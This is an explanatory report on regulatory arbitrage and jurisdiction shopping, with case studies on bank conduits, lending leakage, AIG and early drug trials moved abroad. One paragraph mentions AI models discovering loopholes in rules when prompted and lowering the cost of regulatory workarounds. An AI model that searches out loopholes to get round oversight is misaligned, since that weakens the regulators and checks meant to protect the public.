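# Regulatory arbitrage and jurisdiction shopping as ways around slow approvals

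## Approval delays and the ways around them

Under an approval regime, an activity may not start until a government authority permits it. A company that wants to sell a new pesticide, build a dam or open a casino must first apply, submit its plans and evidence, and wait. The wait often lasts months and sometimes years, and much of the public argument about approvals is about whether it is too long.

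Delays do offer some protection, because an activity affects hardly anyone while its application is pending, and examiners who find a problem can stop it with little harm done. That protection depends on the applicant waiting. Applicants can instead do the same thing in another country, change the form of the contract, describe the product as something that needs no permission, or begin without approval. How much protection remains depends on how quickly a workaround becomes available, how long it stays available and how burdensome it is for the person who uses it.

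### Permission beforehand and liability afterwards

The main alternative to approval is liability. People can start an activity without waiting for permission, but they must compensate anyone they injure if a court finds them responsible. The fear of paying is supposed to make them careful. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared liability with safety regulation as ways to reduce harm and identified four factors that determine which works better.

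Four factors affect the choice between requiring approval in advance and holding companies liable for harm afterwards. The first is knowledge. A manufacturer usually knows its own machine better than any inspector, which is a reason to let it decide and make it pay for its mistakes, but an authority that has read fifty similar applications may know more about a slow-acting poison than any single firm does. The second is the company's ability to pay. A company with assets of one million that causes a hundred million of damage can lose only the one million, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it no more than if the damage were one million. The third is the chance that nobody sues, because the illness appears after twenty years, a thousand factories contributed to it, or each victim lost too little to hire a lawyer. The fourth is administrative cost, which mostly favours liability because courts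 deal only with cases where somebody claims harm, while an approval office has to read every application, including those for harmless products.

Shavell concluded that liability should be the main control on typical torts (wrongs for which a victim can sue for damages), while activities that seriously endanger health or the environment call for direct constraint. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), adds that neither tool alone reduces risk to the right level, because the regulator knows too little and injurers too often avoid being sued or cannot pay. Using both is generally better. Someone who gets around an approval still faces liability. But if Shavell is right about which activities end up heavily regulated, lawmakers had reason to distrust liability as a protection in those cases because it works badly there.

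Regulation is broader than approval: a safety standard can require a guard on every saw without keeping a workshop closed until an inspector has visited. Checking firms beforehand can also encourage useful activity. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that courts make mistakes, which makes lawsuits hard to predict and deters firms from activities that would benefit society. Where society gains more from an activity than the firm does, it can be worthwhile to assess firms' risks in advance, set safety standards on that basis, and reduce or even cancel the liability of firms that comply. If an approval carries that kind of legal protection, firms have a reason to seek it, and they give up the protection if they go around the approval.

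### What the wait buys and what it costs

Correction time is the period in which people can still find a harm and stop it, before the activity has grown too large or too entrenched to reverse. Imagine a new wall insulation that gives off a harmful vapour after its second winter. If liability is the only safeguard, builders install it wherever they can sell it, and it is already in the walls of a hundred thousand homes when the first complaints arrive. If approval takes a little over two years and requires a trial in twenty houses, the vapour appears just as late, but only the people in those twenty houses are exposed and only their walls have to be opened.

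After two years of open sale, a product is hard to withdraw, both because of the scale of its sales and because factory owners, employees, tradesmen trained on it and investors all have reasons to resist. The time available to correct a problem can run out before anyone notices the harm.

A long approval does not necessarily provide time to find and correct mistakes. If an application sits in a queue for twenty of the twenty-four months, nobody learns anything during that time. Some harms are too rare to appear in a trial of twenty houses, or arise only once nearly everyone uses the product, so the trial misses them however long it runs.

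If the insulation is harmless and halves the heating bill, families pay unnecessarily high bills for the two winters it spends awaiting approval. They don't complain, because they have never heard of the product and don't know what they are missing. An injured family is easy to find and may end up in the newspaper. Officials therefore hear much more about harms they let through than about benefits they held up, and an approval can stay slower than it should be for a long time, though how often this happens is disputed. The delay also withholds profit from the company, which gives it a motive to go around the approval process that grows with the wait.

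### Regulatory arbitrage, avoidance and evasion

Regulatory arbitrage is lawyers' term for escaping a rule lawfully. The word "arbitrage" comes from finance, where it means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. The American tax scholar Victor Fleischer, in "Regulatory Arbitrage" (2010), defined regulatory arbitrage as manipulating the structure of a deal to exploit "a gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its regulatory treatment". Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, compares this with several competing definitions and finds strategic design in all of them. When the term is applied to activities as well as deals, it means arranging an activity so that lighter rules apply while its economic substance stays the same.

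The second half of that definition excludes companies that escape a rule by changing what they do. A paint factory that replaces a toxic solvent with water escapes the solvent rules, but that change was presumably the point of the rules. Fleischer's example fits the definition because the company's business stays the same. The company incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, although incorporating in Delaware would be the cheapest way to keep its managers in check. It accepts a somewhat worse legal set-up, which is rational as long as the tax it saves exceeds the extra trouble.

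Arbitrage in this sense is lawful planning. Tax scholars usually call a manoeuvre avoidance if it is legal and evasion if it is not. A company that moves its factory to a country without the rule is avoiding the rule, while one that keeps the factory running at home and tells the inspector it has closed is evading it. The legal scholar Leo Katz coined the word "avoision" for conduct that a court could judge either way, such as the design of the early internet's music-sharing programs. After legal trouble brought down Napster, which ran a centralised service, the designers of Gnutella built a network with almost no central operator to sue. It allowed the same copying but was less stable and slower, which is fairly typical of products designed around a rule.

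Whether a workaround is legal doesn't determine whether it does harm. An approval requirement that mostly shields established firms from competitors may protect nobody else, in which case avoiding it can benefit the public. Pollman cites scholars who credit some legal avoidance with prompting inventions or alerting legislators that they treat similar businesses unequally.

### Four ways around an approval

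Relocation means doing the activity in another place to avoid an approval. Companies can also use it to avoid other kinds of rules. Pollman recounts that in 2018, before the European Union's new data-protection law took effect, Facebook rewrote its terms to move the handling of 1.5 billion users' data from its Irish office to its American headquarters, where privacy law was less strict.

Jurisdiction shopping means choosing the state, country or agency with the lightest rules or fastest approvals. The owners of Kazaa, a music-sharing program, founded it in the Netherlands, but after litigation there they sold it to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, a Pacific island state without a copyright law. Some governments try to attract such companies, and scholars disagree about whether this competition makes rules worse or better. A country that loses the activity still has a strong response in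 market access rules, which apply to whatever is sold or used there, wherever the work was done. If a toy-safety law covers every toy sold in a country, a company gains nothing by moving its factory abroad unless it is willing to stop selling there.

Restructuring means changing the legal form of a transaction or company to avoid an approval or rule. Someone who needs official consent to buy farmland might instead take a ninety-nine-year lease, which lets them farm the same land for roughly the same money without legally buying it. Fleischer retells an early case from Rome, in which small landowners sold themselves into slavery because slaves paid no tax, and went on farming their land under a landlord's protection. The emperor Valens banned the practice in 368.

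Reclassification means presenting an activity as belonging to a category that needs no approval. The jukebox of the 1920s is an example from copyright, where the issue was again a right and not a permit. American law exempted "coin-operated machines" from the rules on public performance of music. The exemption was meant for penny arcades, but it also covered jukeboxes, which took coins and played to a whole bar. Much later, the internet radio company Pandora bought an ordinary broadcasting station so that it would count as a mixed business and pay lower royalties. Pandora combined two routes by changing the shape of the company in order to change its category.

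Entry before permission means starting openly without approval and seeking legalisation afterwards. A homeowner builds a garage and then applies for planning permission, guessing that the council will not order it knocked down. This differs from the other three methods because the approval plainly applies, so there is no gap to exploit between what the project is and how the law treats it. Unlike an ordinary evader, the homeowner conceals nothing, and is betting that the time for correction will run out. Pollman describes the business version, in which the law blocks a new kind of company almost everywhere, so arbitrage gains little and the company needs the law itself to change.

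*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, a 2025 paper on AI governance, also describes regulated firms shifting work across organisational or national borders and replacing a regulated practice with a closely related but less visible one. It adds another response, pushing the risk onto downstream users. The paper treats all of these as rational adaptation by firms under competition. That seems right about motive, but it leaves open how often firms respond in these ways.

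The differences between ways around approvals matter a good deal because each route has to be closed in a different way, although Pollman suggests that technical definitions matter less than the general idea of circumvention. The home authority cannot shut a factory abroad, so stopping a relocation requires either action by the foreign government or a market access rule. An anti-avoidance clause, which requires judges to look at the substance of a deal, can defeat a restructuring. A reclassification lasts until a court or legislature redraws the category. Stopping entry before permission requires no change in the law, but the authority must be willing to enforce it.

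### When a way around is worth taking

Two quantities describe any of these routes in time. Set-up time is how long it takes to get a way around an approval working. Closing lag is how long a way around an approval stays in use before a regulator, court or legislature closes it. Together with the length of the approval they determine how many months of operation an actor gains by not waiting. An actor who cares only about profit then takes the route if

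months saved × monthly gain > set-up cost + expected penalty + lost market access.

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Lost market access is the business the actor loses because customers, partners or governments shut it out.

The known restraints on regulatory arbitrage fit this account fairly well. Fleischer listed legal, professional, ethical and political constraints, and transaction costs, meaning the ordinary expense of making and policing a deal. Anti-avoidance laws shorten the closing lag or raise the penalty. Transaction costs and any continuing expense of an awkward structure are part of the set-up cost. Political constraints matter when a company needs officials' goodwill for its next deal. Fleischer thought lawyers' professional and ethical scruples were "almost trivial" in practice.

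Pollman adds two constraints, which bear mainly on the last term. The first is social licence, the public's tolerance of a company's existence. A company can lose customers and political friends for dodging obligations, but only if people notice. The second is that a company can't choose one law in isolation. If it moves to a country for one lenient rule, it also gets that country's other laws, courts, labour market and investors, and its executives may not want to live there.

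The inequality doesn't account for the many people who obey a rule because it is the rule. It describes a company with a legal department better than it describes the homeowner with the garage.

### One route, with invented numbers

In this invented example, an approval takes D = 24 months. On the day it applies, the applicant also starts setting up a way around the approval, which takes R = 3 months. Once the route is in use, the authorities need C = 18 months to close it.

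The applicant starts operating without approval in month 3, has to stop in month 21, and then waits until the approval arrives in month 24. Unapproved operation can last no longer than the closing lag, C, or the time between set-up and approval, D − R, so it lasts min(C, D − R) = min(18, 21) = 18 months. The applicant is therefore out of operation for 24 − 18 = 6 months instead of 24.

The first three of those six months come before anybody has used the product, and the last three come after eighteen months of growth, when it may be too late to correct problems. An applicant with a second route ready would not lose even those last three. Apple did something similar with its taxes. Pollman reports that when Irish officials cracked down on its arrangement there, Apple moved the strategy to Jersey. However, eighteen months of unapproved operation do produce evidence if someone collects it, although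 the people who supply that evidence bear the risk.

Suppose each month of operation is worth 1 million, the set-up cost is 2 million, the expected penalty is 5 million (a one-in-four chance of a 20 million fine) and the lost market access costs 4 million. The route gains 18 million and costs 11 million, so a profit-seeking applicant takes it. If the authorities could reliably close it within ten months, it would gain only 10 million, the applicant would not use it, and the approval requirement would hold for all 24 months. Faster closing therefore shortens the unapproved period and, past a certain point, removes the reason to start.

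Changing the length of the approval, with everything else fixed, gives a less intuitive result.

| Length of approval | Months the route would save | Does the applicant take it? | Months the approval holds the activity back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | No | 12 |
| 18 | 15 | Yes | 3 |
| 24 | 18 | Yes | 6 |
| 30 | 18 | Yes | 12 |

The twelve-month approval delays the activity twice as long as the twenty-four-month one, because nine months' profit does not cover the cost of going around it. Delaying an applicant who goes around the process by the same twelve months requires a thirty-month approval, and every applicant who follows the rules must wait the full thirty. Different numbers would change these thresholds, and a much larger penalty would remove the effect. But a longer approval can cause less delay than a shorter one, so the official length of an approval is a poor guide to how much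 time it provides for correction.

AI may make such routes cheaper to find and use, and for more actors. Finding gaps in the rules has mostly been work for expensive lawyers, and Fleischer, quoted by Pollman, observed that "the rich, sophisticated, well-advised, and politically connected" escape burdens that others bear. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) argues that machine-readable regulation may also cut the cost of searching for the edge of what is legal, but it only proposes a mechanism and does not measure the effect in any real jurisdiction. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that leading language models can discover loopholes when carefully prompted. In the invented example, if AI cut the set-up cost from 2 million to half a million and the set-up time from three months to one, going around the twelve-month approval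 would save eleven months at a cost of 9.5 million. The applicant would take the route, and the approval would delay the activity by only one month. Cheaper search might also let an actor replace each route as it closes. But it would not reduce a fine or reopen a lost market, and a regulator can run the same search and close a gap before anyone has used it.

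## Banks that restructured to escape capital rules

Capital rules require a bank to keep its capital above a minimum for as long as it is in business, but a licensed bank doesn't need approval for each new loan. Banking shows how quickly large firms find a way around a rule that costs them money, and how long regulators take to close the loophole. It can't show how much of a delay remains when applicants go around a slow approval process, because capital rules impose no waiting period. Banks also report their lending to regulators in detail, so economists can measure how much business moves when a rule tightens.

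Capital rules slow a bank's growth even though they don't make it wait for approval. A bank that must find more capital for every new loan can't double its lending overnight, so if the new loans turn out to be bad, regulators have some time to notice before there are too many of them. A bank that escapes the rules can grow faster.

### How a conduit avoided the capital charge

A bank funds its loans mostly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with capital, which is mainly its shareholders' money. When borrowers default, the shareholders lose first. Under Basel I, a 1988 international agreement, capital had to equal at least 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which ordinary company loans counted in full and safer assets counted for less than their full value.

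Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do, so banks generally prefer to hold less capital than regulators want. Regulators insist on more because a failing bank harms other banks and their borrowers, while its owners can lose only what they invested. Shavell saw the same weakness in liability law when a company cannot pay for the damage it causes.

Banks got around this rule with the asset-backed commercial paper conduit, a separate company that a bank sets up and manages but does not count as part of itself. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) describes the arrangement. The conduit buys loans or securities, often from the bank itself, and typically holds them for three to five years. It pays for them by selling commercial paper, a short-term IOU that usually falls due within 30 days, and then sells new paper to repay the old. The buyers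 are mostly money market funds, which want something as safe as cash. They would not normally lend to an unknown company that owns mortgages, but they buy the conduit's paper because the bank guarantees repayment.

The amount of capital the bank had to hold depended on the wording of that guarantee. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to repay the commercial paper whatever happened to the loans, and regulators required as much capital as if the loans had stayed on its balance sheet. Under a liquidity guarantee, it had to repay only if the loans were not in default. Regulators treated this as help with a temporary shortage of cash, and before July 2004 American regulators required no capital for it.

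Banks then defined default so that the difference hardly mattered. In most contracts, rated assets counted as in default only once they fell below investment grade, and unrated loans only once late payments passed a set level. Both measures changed slowly, while half of the outstanding paper came due within 28 days, so investors who saw trouble coming could almost always collect their money before the guarantee lapsed. The bank therefore kept the risk of the loans, even though its guarantee was in a category that was supposed to carry none.

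Suppose a bank has $100 million of ordinary company loans. The capital it needs depends on where it puts them.

| Arrangement | Required capital |
|---|---|
| On the bank's own balance sheet | $8 million |
| Conduit with a credit guarantee | $8 million |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee, United States before July 2004 | None |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee, United States from July 2004 | $0.8 million |
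| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee, Europe under the basic version of Basel II | $1.6 million |

The $0.8 million is 8% of $10 million, because the rule counted only a tenth of the guaranteed amount. Under Basel II, the successor agreement that European countries were adopting in 2007, the fraction was a fifth. Most conduits also had a small credit guarantee covering 5–10% of their assets, which could add $0.4–0.8 million. Ignoring that addition, $8 million of capital could support $100 million of loans on the bank's balance sheet or, from July 2004, $1 billion in American conduits.

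Conduits made surprisingly little profit. Acharya and colleagues roughly estimate that avoiding the full capital charge saved a bank about 0.4% of the assets a year, because shareholders' money costs more than short-term borrowing. The conduits earned about 0.1%. On $100 million of loans, that is a profit of $100,000 a year, which would have been a loss of $300,000 if the bank had needed full capital. Only a few banks reported these earnings separately, and the estimate relies on figures from two of them, Deutsche Bank and Bank of New York Mellon, so it could be fairly inaccurate. If it is roughly right, conduits were worth running only because of the gap in the rule.

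### A trillion-dollar market and its losses

Acharya and colleagues collected the ratings reports on all 938 conduits that Moody's rated between 2001 and 2009. They checked with people in the market and found that Moody's had rated practically every conduit. In January 2007 there were 301 conduits with $1.24 trillion of commercial paper outstanding. Commercial banks sponsored about 74% of it, and liquidity guarantees covered 61%. Citigroup had $93 billion in its conduits, slightly more than its core regulatory capital of $91 billion. The German state-owned bank Sachsen Landesbank had conduits about ten times the size of its capital.

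Size doesn't prove motive, since banks could have used conduits for other reasons, so the economists studied 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006. Banks with less equity relative to their total assets had more paper under liquidity guarantees. When a bank's equity ratio was one standard deviation higher than another's, it had less of this paper by about 10% of its equity, a big difference given the average of 25%. They found no such pattern for credit guarantees, which protected investors almost as well but saved the bank no capital.

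The pattern almost disappeared when capital was measured by the banks' official ratios. This is roughly what one would expect if banks were using conduits to keep those ratios up, because an official ratio is a poor measure of how short of capital a bank is when the bank has arranged its business to improve it. Regulators in Spain and Portugal required the same capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on the balance sheet, and banks there sponsored no conduits. Two countries are a small sample, and their banks may have differed in other ways, but the comparison fits with the profit estimate.

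The market stopped growing on 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas halted withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate that conduits paid on overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's benchmark rate. Money market funds stopped renewing the conduits' paper, and the amount outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December. This was effectively a bank run on the conduits, which had no deposit insurance and little capital behind them.

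The investors who ran lost very little. No holder of paper with a liquidity or credit guarantee suffered a default up to December 2008, and 97.5% of all the paper escaped default. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the banks lost $68 billion if conduit assets fell 5% in value and $204 billion if they fell 15%, while outside investors lost at most $5 billion. These loss rates are assumptions, because banks did not publish the real ones. Sachsen Landesbank could not honour its guarantees and needed a bailout by 17 August, eight days after the run began.

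Full capital charges of 8% of assets would not have covered a 15% loss. Their main effect would have been to make conduits unprofitable before any losses occurred. The thirty largest sponsors together avoided holding about $69 billion of capital, equal to 6% of the capital they had, but for some of the German banks the share was a quarter or more.

### How long the gap stayed open

Regulators and accountants knew about conduits years before the run. The energy company Enron had used similar vehicles to hide its debts. After Enron collapsed in 2001, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that sets American accounting standards, began to review such vehicles. The market stopped growing while banks waited for the result. In January 2003 the Board directed firms to include the vehicles in their accounts, and in December it issued a revised directive with instructions for doing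 so.

Banks had already found a way around the new accounting rule. A conduit would sell an outside investor a note that absorbed the conduit's expected loss, the average loss predicted from past default rates. Those rates were very low, so the notes came to only about 0.1% of conduit assets by one industry estimate. Under the accounting rules, this was enough to keep the conduit off the bank's balance sheet, although the bank still bore nearly all the losses in a bad year. Bank of America's largest conduit issued its notes in October 2003, nine months after the first directive, so its set-up time, in the sense of the invented example above, was nine months or less. Citibank restructured two conduits and kept less than $1 billion of some $93 billion on its books.

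In July 2004 the four federal banking agencies permanently allowed banks to leave conduit assets out of their risk-weighted assets, even where accounting rules put those assets on the balance sheet. They also required banks to hold a tenth of the normal capital for liquidity guarantees. The guarantees had previously required no capital, but banks had feared a much stricter rule. Commercial banks' paper with liquidity guarantees then grew from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007.

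The agencies did not reverse this until after the crisis. In September 2009, the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS (2009) proposed to end the exclusion. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies Issue Final Rule for Regulatory Capital Standards* (2010) announced the final rule on 21 January 2010, after the accounting rules had also changed. The rule gave banks an optional phase-in, but Diana Golobay reported at the time that it did not cover conduits to which a bank gave implicit support.

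Regulators therefore took five and a half years, counted from July 2004, to close the route. Money market funds had started to run after three years, so the closure came about two and a half years too late to prevent the run. The lag would be longer if counted from the earlier period, when liquidity guarantees carried no charge.

In 2003 Moody's was already telling its readers that a conduit let a bank serve customers "without using the sponsor's balance sheet or holding incremental regulatory capital". The regulatory agencies considered the arrangement in public and chose to permit most of it, so slow detection was not to blame. A regulator that spots a workaround early may not close it early, particularly if large firms have built a business on it and nobody has yet lost money.

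### When borrowers go to another lender

In the conduit case, the bank that escaped the rule kept both the business and the risk. Business can also move to other lenders without any bank trying to avoid the rule, because when a rule makes one bank lend less, its customers may borrow from a lender the rule doesn't cover. Economists call this leakage. In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) measured it in Britain.

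Britain was a good place to study capital rules because its regulator, the Financial Services Authority, set a separate minimum for each bank and changed it from time to time. Between 1998 and 2007 these minimums ranged from 8% to 23%. They applied to British banks and subsidiaries of foreign banks, 104 in all, but not to the 173 foreign branches in the data. A subsidiary is a separate local company, while a branch is legally part of the foreign bank, so the foreign bank's home regulator set the branch's capital requirement, usually at 8%. A company in London could borrow from a British bank, a foreign subsidiary or a foreign branch.

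When the British regulator raised a bank's capital requirement by one percentage point, the growth of its lending to businesses outside finance fell by 5.7 to 8 percentage points. Banks mostly met the tighter requirement by lending less, and the study found no sign that they raised more capital.

It then matched each foreign branch with regulated banks that lent to the same industries. The economists used changes in the capital requirement to isolate the part of those banks' lending that regulation had changed, since a recession, for example, would cut lending by everyone and hide the effect. For each 1% reduction in lending growth at the regulated banks, growth at the branches rose by about 3%. The average branch lent £630 million against £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank, but there were more branches, so the share of the lost lending that they replaced was about

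3.0 × (0.63 ÷ 9.5) × (173 ÷ 104) ≈ 0.33.

If a tighter rule led regulated banks to cut lending by £100 million, foreign branches would lend about £33 million more, so total lending would still fall by about £67 million.

The calculation would be misleading if the regulator had raised requirements at banks whose loans were already going bad, because those banks might have cut their lending anyway. Aiyar and colleagues found that changes in banks' write-offs did not predict changes in their requirements, and official reviews suggest that the regulator paid more attention to management and internal systems than to loan books. They concede that they can't rule the problem out entirely. They also think a third is probably too low for total leakage, because companies could also borrow from lenders abroad or sell bonds, although those are weaker substitutes for a local bank that knows the business.

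Losing a third of the rule's effect is a much better result for regulators than the conduits, which let banks escape nine-tenths or all of the charge. The difference probably depends on who has to make the effort. A bank needed lawyers and a new company to set up a conduit, but could then use it for billions of dollars of loans. Borrowers who change banks must each find one that trusts them, and many can't.

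After the financial crisis, US mortgage lending shifted from banks toward companies that take no deposits and so face lighter rules. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018), Buchak, Matvos and colleagues found that these companies' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Two possible reasons are that regulators had become stricter with banks and that some of the newer lenders had moved the application online, which borrowers liked.

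To separate the effects of regulation and technology, the study compared parts of the country where banks had been more or less exposed to four increases in regulatory burden, including higher capital requirements and lawsuits over past mortgages. Banks retreated further where their burden had grown more, and the mortgage companies filled part of the gap. A model of the market then attributed roughly 60% of the mortgage companies' national growth to regulation and 30% to technology. An earlier draft gave about 55% and 35%, so the exact split depends on the model, but regulation accounts for the larger share in both versions.

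For the borrower, who still had a mortgage, this was mostly arbitrage in the sense of keeping the economic substance the same. For the financial system, it differed somewhat from a conduit, because most of these companies sold their loans soon after making them, largely into government-backed programmes. The risk of default left the lender, and much of it ended up with the government.

### AIG and the choice of regulator

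American financial firms could also choose among regulators, because the type of licence determined which agency supervised them. In March 2007 Countrywide, one of the country's largest mortgage lenders, converted its national bank into a savings bank. This moved it from supervision by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve to supervision by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw savings banks and their parent companies. The OTS was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, so it had a reason to attract large firms.

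The better-known case is the insurer AIG. It owned a savings bank, which the OTS had approved in 1999. The bank was a tiny part of a group with about a trillion dollars of assets, but owning it made the OTS, a lenient regulator, the supervisor of the whole group. A unit called AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps, which work like insurance against losses on loans and bonds. At the end of 2007 these covered about $527 billion of highly rated debt. Banks, mainly in Europe, had bought around $379 billion of that protection so that they could hold less capital against their own loans, which is a form of regulatory arbitrage.

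When the credit crisis worsened, AIG could not meet its counterparties' demands for collateral, and in September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion to prevent its collapse. Most of the damage came from swaps on mortgage securities, not from the swaps that European banks had bought to save capital. The OTS had examined the group but recognised how dangerous the swaps were only very late. AIG may well have wanted a savings bank for ordinary commercial reasons, so Countrywide is a clearer example of deliberate jurisdiction shopping. AIG's history is better evidence of what can go wrong when a small subsidiary determines who supervises a giant group.

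### Supervising the whole group

The usual response to both problems is consolidated supervision, in which one authority supervises an entire financial group and applies capital rules to its combined balance sheet. If a bank moves $100 million of loans to a conduit it controls, the group still needs $8 million of capital for them. The authority can also see when one part of a group has guaranteed another.

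The 2010 capital rule took this approach. It ended the exclusion for conduits and let regulators treat a company as part of a bank for capital purposes even if the accounting rules did not, in line with what the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, called the "risk relationship" between them. This matters because the expected-loss notes had worked by satisfying an accounting test. A bank can redesign a contract to pass a test it knows in advance, but it is harder to design around a regulator who may look at who will actually pay. The rule also creates some uncertainty for banks that aren't trying to evade anything.

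Legal power to supervise a whole group does not guarantee effective supervision. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was AIG's consolidated supervisor, and European authorities had accepted it in that role, but it lacked the expertise, and perhaps the inclination, to challenge a global derivatives business. Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and gave the Federal Reserve supervision of the companies that owned savings banks.

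Consolidated supervision also stops at the edge of the group, so it can't prevent a borrower from leaving a regulated bank for a mortgage company with a different owner. For foreign branches, the authority that sets the capital requirement is in another country, so the host country needs its help. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied*, concluded that only international cooperation would prevent arbitrage between domestic banks and foreign branches. Basel III, the agreement that followed the crisis, provides for such cooperation on the extra capital that regulators can demand during a lending boom. When one country raises that requirement, others apply it to their own banks' loans there, so a bank can't avoid it by lending from across the border. This resembles a market access rule because the requirement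 depends on where the borrower is.

Some business lending has since moved to private credit funds, which lend money from pension funds, insurers and other investors directly to companies. These funds now manage well over a trillion dollars. Stricter capital rules for banks plausibly explain part of their growth, but the funds also offer borrowers speed and flexible terms, and they grew during years when investors were looking for higher returns. As with mortgages, growth alone doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

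Unlike the conduits, many of the funds lock up investors' money for years, so a run like that of August 2007 would be much harder. However, banks lend to the funds, and American banks' loans to non-bank financial firms of all kinds passed $1 trillion in 2025, partly because banks reclassified existing loans. A bank that lends to a well-capitalised fund has some protection, because the fund's investors lose first. If the investors' share is small, or if the bank has promised cash when the fund runs short, the bank bears more of the risk, as it did with the conduits.

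## Drug trials moved abroad

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) twice, first to test the drug on people and then to sell it. Unlike capital rules, both requirements make companies wait, so drug trials are a more direct test of whether correction time remains when companies can go elsewhere. A company can avoid the first approval by running its early trials abroad, but it still needs the second to sell to Americans.

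### Thirty days of review after a year or more of preparation

Before a company gives an unapproved drug to anyone in the United States, it must file an investigational new drug application, or IND. The application contains the results of animal tests, a description of how the company makes the drug and a plan for the trial. The FDA then has 30 days to object by imposing a "clinical hold". If it doesn't, the trial may go ahead. An institutional review board, a committee that protects research subjects, must also approve the plan.

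The first trial is normally Phase 1, a small study of what dose people can tolerate and how their bodies process the drug. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 usually compares it with an existing treatment or a placebo in a much larger group. The company applies for permission to sell the drug only after these trials.

The 30-day review is a small part of the time it takes to start a trial. Companies usually get one advisory meeting with the FDA before they file. According to Nguyen in *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?*, on average more than a year passes between that meeting and the filing, and it is often two years before the trial begins. In the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), Karim Mikhail, who heads the agency's centre for biological medicines, partly blames the FDA's own guidance. It was not written specifically for Phase 1, so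 companies are unsure what to submit and send too much for fear of a clinical hold. Elsewhere the FDA estimates that companies could save 6 to 12 months by producing only the data that a first trial requires.

Some of this preparation protects people. Animal tests can reveal that a drug damages the liver before anyone takes it, but contract negotiations by a hospital's lawyers produce no information about the drug. A reform could cut a month from either, and the total time saved would be the same.

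### Faster starts in Australia and China

Under Australia's Clinical Trial Notification scheme, the company notifies the national regulator but doesn't wait for it to review the study data, because an ethics committee does that. According to a law firm's comparison on Mondaq, companies can give the first dose within five to six weeks and claim a tax rebate of 43.5% on eligible research spending.

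China's drug regulator used to take years to review trial applications. Thomas Bollyky of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, told Congress in July 2026 that the main reforms date from 2018, when the regulator began cutting reviews to months and then to weeks (Bollyky 2026, *Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation*). The target for eligible innovative drugs is now 30 working days, down from 60.

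China has a second track, the investigator-initiated trial, which doctors or scientists lead instead of a drug company. Bloomberg's *Child died in Chinese biotech firm’s gene editing trial* explains that researchers at major hospitals can use this track to test new therapies without approval from the national drug regulator. Whether an injection needs the regulator's permission may therefore depend on who is formally in charge of the study. The track gives academics a way to do research, but a company that supplies the drug also gets human results early, so it could classify its own trial as investigator-initiated to avoid needing approval.

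| Where the first trial takes place | Who reviews it beforehand | Official timing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | FDA and an institutional review board | 30 days for the FDA's review |
| Australia, notification scheme | Ethics committee | First dose possible in five to six weeks |
| China, company trial of an eligible innovative drug | National regulator and an ethics committee | 30 working days for the regulator's review |
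| China, investigator-initiated trial | The hospital and its ethics committee | No review by the national drug regulator |

Thirty working days is about six weeks, so the official Chinese review is longer than the American one. Companies save time in China before and after the review, because they may need less paperwork, hospitals get ready sooner and patients enrol more quickly. According to FDA figures cited by Mondaq, enrolment is two to three times as fast in China as in the US, partly because China has many patients who have not yet had other treatments.

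Estimates of the time and money saved by running early trials in China vary a lot. Bollyky told Congress that these trials are three to five times faster there, at a third to a half of the American cost. An opinion article on BioSpace, a biotech news site, cites industry figures that Phase 1 studies in China are roughly 50% faster and 30–40% cheaper, with about seven months saved on a typical first trial. A trial that cost $3 million in the United States would cost $1–1.5 million in China by Bollyky's estimate and $1.8–2.1 million by the industry figures.

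In August 2026 the FDA wrote that Phase 1 trials "may take up to two years to complete" in the United States but take nine months in China. This compares an upper limit for the United States with what seems to be a typical figure for China. *FDA Opens Applications For New Pilot To Shorten Drug Approval Times*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, also gives a figure of two years, but as the time needed to start a first trial rather than finish one. China is clearly faster, but the FDA's figures probably overstate the usual gap.

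### How foreign results return to the FDA

A trial abroad would be of little use to most companies if they had to repeat it at home, but an American regulation, 21 CFR 312.120, usually makes that unnecessary. It lets the FDA accept a foreign study conducted without an investigational new drug application (IND) as support for a later IND or for an application to sell the drug. The researchers must have followed good clinical practice, an international standard that includes independent ethical review and the subjects' informed consent. The FDA must also be able to check the data by inspecting the site if it thinks this necessary. The rule took this form in 2008.

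A company with a new cancer drug might give it to thirty patients in Melbourne or Shanghai, find a tolerable dose, and then file an IND for a Phase 2 trial in Boston with the foreign results attached. The drug then enters the American system at Phase 2 instead of Phase 1. In the inequality from the start of this report, the expected penalty is zero because the foreign trial is lawful, and the lost market access is small as long as the FDA accepts the data.

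The foreign subjects lose protection. Bollyky points out that when a trial in China has no IND, the FDA learns of it only if the company later submits the results. By then the subjects have already received the drug, so American approval comes too late to prevent any injury, and they depend entirely on the review in their own country.

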